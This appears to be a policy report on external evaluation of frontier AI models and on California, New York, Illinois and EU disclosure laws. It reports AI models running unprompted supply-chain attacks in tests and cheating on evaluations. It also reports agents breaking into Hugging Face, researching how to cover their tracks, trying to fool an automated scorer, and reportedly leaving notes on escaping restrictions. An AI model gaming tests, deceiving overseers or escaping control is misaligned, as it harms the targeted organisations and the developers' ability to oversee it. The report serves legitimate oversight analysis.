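AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with the cyber classifiers off, this time entirely in simulation. It checked whether the model would carry out an unprompted supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, against targets outside the scope of the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These percentages fit 14 and 3 runs out of 48, though other totals are possible. If each model had 48 runs, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

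Both tests could be accurate. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on a model's skill as well as its willingness to attack. Suppose both models attempted the attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in three quarters of its attempts while Sol succeeded in a sixth. Astra would complete the attack in 30% of all runs and Sol in about 7%, even though they were equally willing. The rate of attempts would show how much of the difference came from skill. A company about to give Astra access to its network should still care about Astra's 29.2% completion rate, because a completed attack does the same damage whatever explains the difference between the models.

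Socket noted that OpenAI's system card had mentioned outside tests with attacks of this kind, but its launch announcement had not. The Next Web reported AISI's figures on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

Outside tests sometimes give more reassuring results than the developer's own. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, in environments without public internet access. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, but that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the "Elite" category. But OpenAI's experts had watched Astra develop working attacks on the official release of a hardened browser and on a hardened operating system. They gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents, and the browser attack took 41 hours in total. An outside tester with a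 smaller budget could easily miss such an ability.

Irregular also published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes a condition missing from OpenAI's summary. The test had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so the flaw Irregular describes would not be enough to take over a browser with ordinary settings. The result is therefore less alarming than "Astra successfully attacked a browser" suggests. Readers are more likely to get such details when the tester can publish separately from the developer.

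### Models whose developers published little

Outside testing adds most when the developer has published little or nothing, as with Z.ai and DeepSeek. In July AISI published hacking results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Both are open-weight, so AISI didn't need the developers' permission to test them.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how many months open models lag behind closed ones. AISI finds an older closed model with a similar score and counts the months between the two releases. It used two kinds of test:

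- 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

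AISI concludes that the best open models are four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The apparent narrowing rests on very few models, and the two ranges overlap. The method also depends on when companies release closed models. AISI warns that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. But AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability.

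The price of a run may matter as much as the lag. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated runs would help if V4-Pro fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. AISI couldn't tell from the results whether models stall because they lack hacking skill or because they can't keep a long plan going.

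Competitors can test open-weight models too, as Anthropic did with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Anthropic has the staff and computing power to do this well, but it sells closed models and could benefit if governments or customers saw open ones as dangerous. A sceptic who knew the test conditions could repeat the test, because the model's weights are public.

### A result that depended on how testers counted cheating

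METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The tasks test general programming rather than hacking, but the cheating METR found is a problem for both kinds of test.

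Sol cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer to one task. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

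A strong model's time horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks, so judging a few attempts at those tasks differently can change the estimate a lot. METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate Sol, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

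OpenAI had already acknowledged in its system card that Sol sometimes cheated and fabricated research results, R&D World reported. METR added a comparison with other models, detecting more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It also showed that the choice of scoring rule could change the result more than twentyfold.

In at least one hacking test, OpenAI gives no credit for cheating. When it tested Astra on ExploitGym, it used an automated judge to check that each attack exploited the intended flaw rather than a shortcut.

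METR still concluded that Sol hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion wasn't fully independent of the developer. METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's misbehaviour. If later models appear to misbehave less, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR argues that ordinary testing before release can't show which has happened, because finding out requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

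### Who can stop a tester from publishing?

METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol. OpenAI had given METR access to the final version of the model, a version without the usual refusals, and the model's raw reasoning. In return, METR had signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed the report. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says it didn't change any conclusions because of it.

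But OpenAI had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR disclosed this and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR had also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used.

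If a company has the right to block publication of outside tests, the published ones may be a selected sample, just like a developer's own results, even if the company never seems to use that right.

AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't need income from developers, but it relies on them for access to closed models before release and for permission to switch off filters. It told OpenAI about the July incident on 3 August and published its account the next day, which left OpenAI little time to influence the text.

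The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* describes the institute's testing arrangements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release, and that November it published a joint evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the UK's AISI. It later authorized Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, to run tests for it. Developers could choose whether to share those results with governments, so they could keep bad results private. The framework for the White House's voluntary reviews in 2026 is also private, so the public can't easily tell what American officials now test or find.

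Irregular and Gray Swan are commercial testers. Gray Swan, which develops tools for attacking AI systems automatically, worked with OpenAI to test how well Astra resists malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. OpenAI included findings from both firms in its system card. Such firms depend on developers for access and future work, which gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing a client. Nothing in Irregular's Astra results suggests that it held back, since it reported severe flaws in widely used software. However, readers might not notice if a firm had softened a finding.

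### Embedded evaluators since September

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He immediately committed Anthropic to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access could discover that a company had run a hacking test and not published the result, which they couldn't learn by testing the model alone.

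Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, according to a person familiar with the negotiations.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

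These are much better terms than METR had for its report on Sol. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six evaluators as they would with colleagues, and that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the team's work.

OpenAI named four evaluators on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as a pilot. Details of their tasks and terms come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

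| Evaluator and company | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Access close to an employee's; no veto on findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without detection | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information |
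| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks on site; approved models, documents and researchers |
| METR at OpenAI | Model behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models during training | "Deep access"; works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

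The four tasks at OpenAI do not include checking whether the company's published hacking results are complete. The evaluators may still learn something about this, but only if they see the relevant records or speak to the relevant people.

Evaluators' access to OpenAI's employees is the most disputed part. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

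Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, other employees might reasonably hesitate before telling an evaluator about a missing test.

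In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, because employees don't normally need approval to talk to their colleagues. Even so, OpenAI has promised the evaluators internal resources such as source code, training data and unreleased models, well beyond what METR received in June.

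### Weaknesses of outside testing

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced terms that let METR publish without a veto, which answers part of the criticism. But the arrangement is still voluntary, and Anthropic chose its evaluator.

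Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate Anthropic, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which avoids the conflict but limits the work to what donors will pay for.

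Outside testers often have little time as well. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The researchers still corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents had attacked. This suggests that a short visit with access to transcripts may be more useful than months of testing without that access.

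Models may also recognize that they are in a test. METR saw Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and a model that does this may behave better than it would in real use. Conversely, a model that thinks the whole internet is part of the test may behave worse than usual, and AISI couldn't establish when its agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

Outside testing has caused some of the incidents, including the break-in at a real website during Irregular's tests for OpenAI. OpenAI blamed a misconfiguration. A source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* says instead that the internet access was meant to make the tests realistic, but the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

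OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside tests, Irregular began a paper on safe practice, and AISI decided it must now justify internet access each time. Sealing off a test makes it safer but less realistic. AISI's agents could not have approached a real maintainer from a sealed network. Simulated targets may be a good compromise, since AISI observed similar behaviour with them in the Astra test.

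A final weakness is that so much of this work depends on METR. It helped investigate OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, is looking into Anthropic's break-ins, and has embedded evaluators at Anthropic and agreed to embed them at OpenAI. AISI also turned to METR for an independent review of its own July incident. If METR's methods overlook a problem, several supposedly separate checks could all miss it.

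## What does the law require, and which gaps would it have closed?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk when they release a frontier model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the EU has its own rules. These laws would have prevented some of the late and missing documents of 2025. But none requires developers to publish a hacking score, and most of the break-ins of 2026 probably fall outside the American definitions of a reportable incident.

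### The main laws compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the oldest of the three state laws. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with affiliated companies, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers must still publish a report when they release such a model, but it needs only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

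New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws use the same core template.

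The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Act states its duties broadly, and the safety and security chapter of a July 2025 Code of Practice gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the Act, but must show in some other way that it does.

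The Illinois deadlines, penalties and start dates in the table come from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the software vendor Carahsoft, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Thresholds close to California's | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
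| Public at release | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | As in California | A transparency report with summaries of risk assessments | Under the Code, summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Only to an authority | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | As in California | As in California | The full framework and model report; incident reports |
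| Reportable incident | Certain events causing death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | As in California | Close to California's | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same risk | 2 to 15 days under the Code; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
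| Redaction | Allowed for trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties; the developer must describe and justify it | As in California | Specified information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Under the Code, allowed for details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 | No yearly audit; outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
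| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it. New York gives them 72 hours, which can start earlier, once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Developers in New York therefore can't put off reporting until they have finished investigating. Both states let developers correct their reports later.

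Two other Californian bills from 2025 deal with who checks AI models. As introduced, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would give developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would list them publicly and accept complaints about them. Neither bill deals with publishing test results, though a public list of auditors would help readers judge who had checked a model.

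The UK has no equivalent law, and its AI Security Institute tests closed models before release only with the developers' agreement. If a public chatbot or similar service could influence public opinion, China requires its provider to register the algorithms and pass a security assessment, the results of which go to officials.

The US has no federal equivalent either. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, he complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes an earlier White House executive order that sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

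### A model released with no hacking results

SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new flagship model to publish summaries of its "assessments of catastrophic risks" and their results no later than the release. The duty covers assessments made under the developer's own safety framework. If the system card contains nothing about hacking, whether the law required those results depends largely on whether the framework promises a hacking test.

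If a company's framework promises a test for a model and the company publishes no result, it has probably broken the law. It either ran the test and didn't summarize the result, or skipped the test and failed to comply with its framework, and SB 53 allows a penalty for either. But frameworks often leave room for judgment. OpenAI's, for example, doesn't promise tests for every model, so a company with a framework like that could lawfully release a minor update with no hacking result.

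The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out some kinds of hacking. The California Legislature defined it as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. Incidents involving biological and other weapons of mass destruction count if the model gives a person "expert-level assistance", but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

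Most companies use two hacking thresholds, but only the one for autonomous attacks clearly fits SB 53's definition. A company could argue that it doesn't have to publish anything about how much its model helps a novice criminal, because the criminal is supervising the attack. That result seems strange, since such help is one of the main reasons to worry about these models.

Even when the duty applies, a short summary may satisfy it. The sentence "The model did not reach our threshold for autonomous cyberattacks" reports an assessment's result without giving a score, token budget or number of attempts. A developer that redacts something must describe and justify the redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules don't help much here, because a developer can leave an alarming score out of a summary without redacting anything.

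A separate clause of SB 53 bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This might cover a company that calls its model safe while holding a test result that suggests otherwise, but it wouldn't cover a company that stays silent.

SB 53 is much better at preventing late reports. A developer must publish by the time it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, not mainly for testing or development. Anthropic's partners received Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software, which looks like use, so Anthropic would have needed to publish its summaries before giving them the model. The same reading would apply to the cyber defenders who received Gemini 4 Argon before Google published its long safety report, though Google could still have complied with a brief summary in a model card.

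Two of the least informative documents of 2025 came from DeepSeek, for R1, and Meta, for Llama 4 Maverick. Both models were probably too small for SB 53 to cover. DeepSeek has reported that R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Meta's figures for Maverick, 17 billion parameters and about 22 trillion tokens, give 2.2 × 10^24. Meta also used a larger model to help train Maverick, but SB 53 doesn't clearly count that computing power.

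xAI hasn't published the equivalent figures for Grok 3 and Grok 4, but they were probably much larger. If they were over the threshold, SB 53 would have ruled out both the five months without a card for Grok 3 and the six-week wait for Grok 4's. Google couldn't have excused the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview, since the public was already using it. And OpenAI's reason for not writing a card for GPT-4.1, that it wasn't a frontier model, would have depended on a number and not on the company's opinion.

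The EU's rules would do more to ensure that a hacking result exists. The Code lists cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must assess for every covered model, and the full model report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also demand documents and run its own evaluation of the model, so an official who found no hacking result could ask for one. The public would normally see only a high-level description, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

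### A breach during a test

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

1. Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury. (Weights are the numbers that make up the trained model.)
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
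4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Nothing here excludes an incident just because it happened in testing or involved an unreleased model. But OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, and there is no sign that they caused anything like $1 billion in damage. OpenAI had clearly lost control of them, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The only clause that might still apply is the one on deception.

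The exception for evaluations probably wouldn't have excused OpenAI. Its agents were taking ExploitGym, a test designed to elicit attacks on software, not deception of the developer. Deception during that test therefore doesn't fall under "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the developer would have to report it if the rest of the clause applied.

It is harder to decide whether the rest applied. The Jerusalem Post cites the finding by METR and Redwood Research that the agents did "extensive research" on how to cover their tracks. The agents also aimed to fool the automated scorer. That sounds like deception, and a scorer is arguably one of the developer's controls. But escaping through a software flaw isn't necessarily deceptive, and the agents may have been hiding from Hugging Face more than from OpenAI. OpenAI could also argue that the episode didn't materially increase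 the risk of a catastrophe, though that would be hard to defend when hundreds of agents attacked a real company for days. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would have filed a report.

If the clause applied, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible. A regulator might instead have argued that OpenAI discovered the incident on 27 June, when its staff traced an alert to misbehaving agents. The deadline would then have been 12 July, the second day of the attack.

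The other incidents of 2026 fit the definition less well.

| Incident | Death, injury or catastrophic damage | Deception of the developer | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | None known | Arguable | Uncertain |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | None known | None known; the agent got past a government website's restrictions | Probably not |
| Anthropic: three organizations | None known | None known; the internet connection was open by mistake | Probably not |
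| AI Security Institute: Claude Mythos 5 | None known | The agent deceived a software maintainer, not Anthropic | Probably not |

The Mythos 5 case shows how narrow the clause is, because the law would treat deceiving a stranger as less serious than deceiving Anthropic. A definition based on unauthorized access to other people's systems, without requiring injury, would have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins.

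New York uses the same definition as California, so its shorter deadline wouldn't cover any more incidents. The EU seems more likely to have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn their model was involved, so OpenAI's deadline would have been 25 July. Even so, the requirement may not have applied, because the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that aren't yet on the market, and an internal prototype did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, was also involved. In any case, the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August.

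The public would not have seen any of these reports. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymized annual totals, starting in 2027. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to warn the organization its model broke into. If the Medicare breach had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell California's Office of Emergency Services but might not have told Services Australia.

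The law usefully lets anyone report an incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report with the Office of Emergency Services before OpenAI knew it was responsible. But the Office must review reports from developers, while it only "may" review those from the public.

### A dangerous model used only inside a company

A company that keeps a model for its own staff doesn't have to publish a release report in California or New York, because employees aren't third parties. But California's SB 53 requires the company's published framework to describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, a company can use a different schedule only if the state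 agrees.

The internal-use summaries are confidential, and California's rules for sharing them are stricter than its rules for incident reports. SB 53 expressly allows the Office to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but it doesn't expressly allow the same for the summaries. The yearly public report doesn't draw on the summaries either. New York expressly allows its office to share both kinds of document with other government bodies.

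If OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risk from the internal models that worried their employees in November, California officials should have received summaries. Those officials may then have known more than the public did. But they depend on the company's own account. SB 53 gives them no new power to inspect the model or test records.

The EU's rules mostly apply once a provider places a model on the market. A model used only for internal processes can fall outside them, as long as those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. A company that used such a model only for research might not have to report anything. Anthropic's voluntary promise to publicly discuss a significantly riskier internal model within 30 days goes further than any of these laws.

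Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish or silence employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. This rule covers only staff whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law may protect others. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Two of the people OpenAI dismissed in October believed they had lost their jobs over communication with evaluators, and it isn't clear that this part of SB 53 would have protected them.

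### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a hacking risk and came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026) reports the arguments on both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

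The missing safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that a High model needs them only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that the company's experts agreed.

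But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI couldn't rule the ability out, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework was unambiguous. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also weakens OpenAI's case by promoting the model as able to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Long-running tasks don't necessarily need the kind of autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but readers could fairly ask where the company drew the line.

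The Midas Project seems to have had the better reading of the framework, because the 2025 version calls for protection against a High model's own misbehaviour before staff use the model on a large scale. Good faith might not have been a complete defence, since SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI could still have argued that its reading was correct, or that any violation wasn't severe enough for a large penalty.

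California's attorney general declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so The Midas Project can't bring the case itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

The dispute was possible only because OpenAI had published its High rating and its explanation in the system card, which let outsiders compare the release with the framework. Being open to such comparisons gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, said that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since companies choose their own plans and can change them. OpenAI now has a separate framework for its legal duties, so in a future case the company and the state might disagree about whether a promise in the Preparedness Framework is legally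 binding.

### The attorneys general and Hugging Face

On 3 August 2026, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), made three demands:

- OpenAI should preserve all potentially relevant records.
- It should make sure that nobody faced retaliation for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activity.
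- It should immediately stop internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced attacks, until it could show that it could run them safely.

None of the 15 states had a frontier AI law like SB 53. The attorneys general relied on consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which they thought OpenAI might have broken. Their letter quotes press reports that an agent had left notes on how other agents could free themselves from OpenAI's restrictions, and that monitoring systems "had been disconnected" in earlier tests. If those reports are accurate and a model disconnected the systems, they would strengthen the case for treating the events as a critical safety incident in California.

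The list includes records of past evaluations with ExploitGym, earlier intrusions by OpenAI's models, and staff complaints about safeguards, which would fill many of the gaps in the public account. But OpenAI only had to keep these records. The letter didn't ask it to hand them over or publish them, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* presented the letter as a demand for transparency.

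The demand to stop testing could have made matters worse if it had lasted, because OpenAI and the public would have known less about whether a model had reached OpenAI's High or Critical level. The attorneys general allowed for testing to resume under proper control, which is a reasonable condition after a break-in. OpenAI evidently hadn't stopped these tests permanently, since it published new ExploitGym scores in November.

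Later in August, Alabama opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke the state's consumer-protection laws, according to The Jerusalem Post. Those laws mostly concern unfair or deceptive business practices, so they don't fit an attack on another company well. But attorneys general can usually demand documents in consumer-protection cases, so Alabama's might obtain test results that SB 53 never required OpenAI to report.

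### Cost, paperwork, conflicting rules and secrets

Companies object to the cost of compliance, particularly for audits. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* notes that the Illinois audit "remains contentious among some industry groups". New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running the regulatory system. But the expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a company can meet the publication duty with the system card it already writes.

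For a large developer, the American penalties are low compared with the cost of doing the work. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum would be $600 million. New York originally planned penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reports, but the final law cut both by 90%. A company that cares only about fines might decide that publishing an alarming result would hurt it more than paying one. Reputation and the threat of stricter laws probably matter more than fines to most large developers.

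A second objection is that companies will complete the required paperwork without becoming any safer. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee itself called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint supports this, since it came from a watchdog that had read the published documents closely.

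Illinois requires a yearly audit. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a change from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. An auditor might discover a withheld hacking score, but the audit's purpose is to check whether the company followed its own framework. A company that commits to very little in its framework can pass and still publish very little. The first audits are also more than a year away.

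The complaint that state rules conflict is weaker than it was. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an "emerging patchwork" of state laws. But New York changed its law partly to avoid this, and a company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours will normally meet the ordinary deadline in California, New York and Illinois. California and New York can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. Illinois has a similar arrangement that also covers audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

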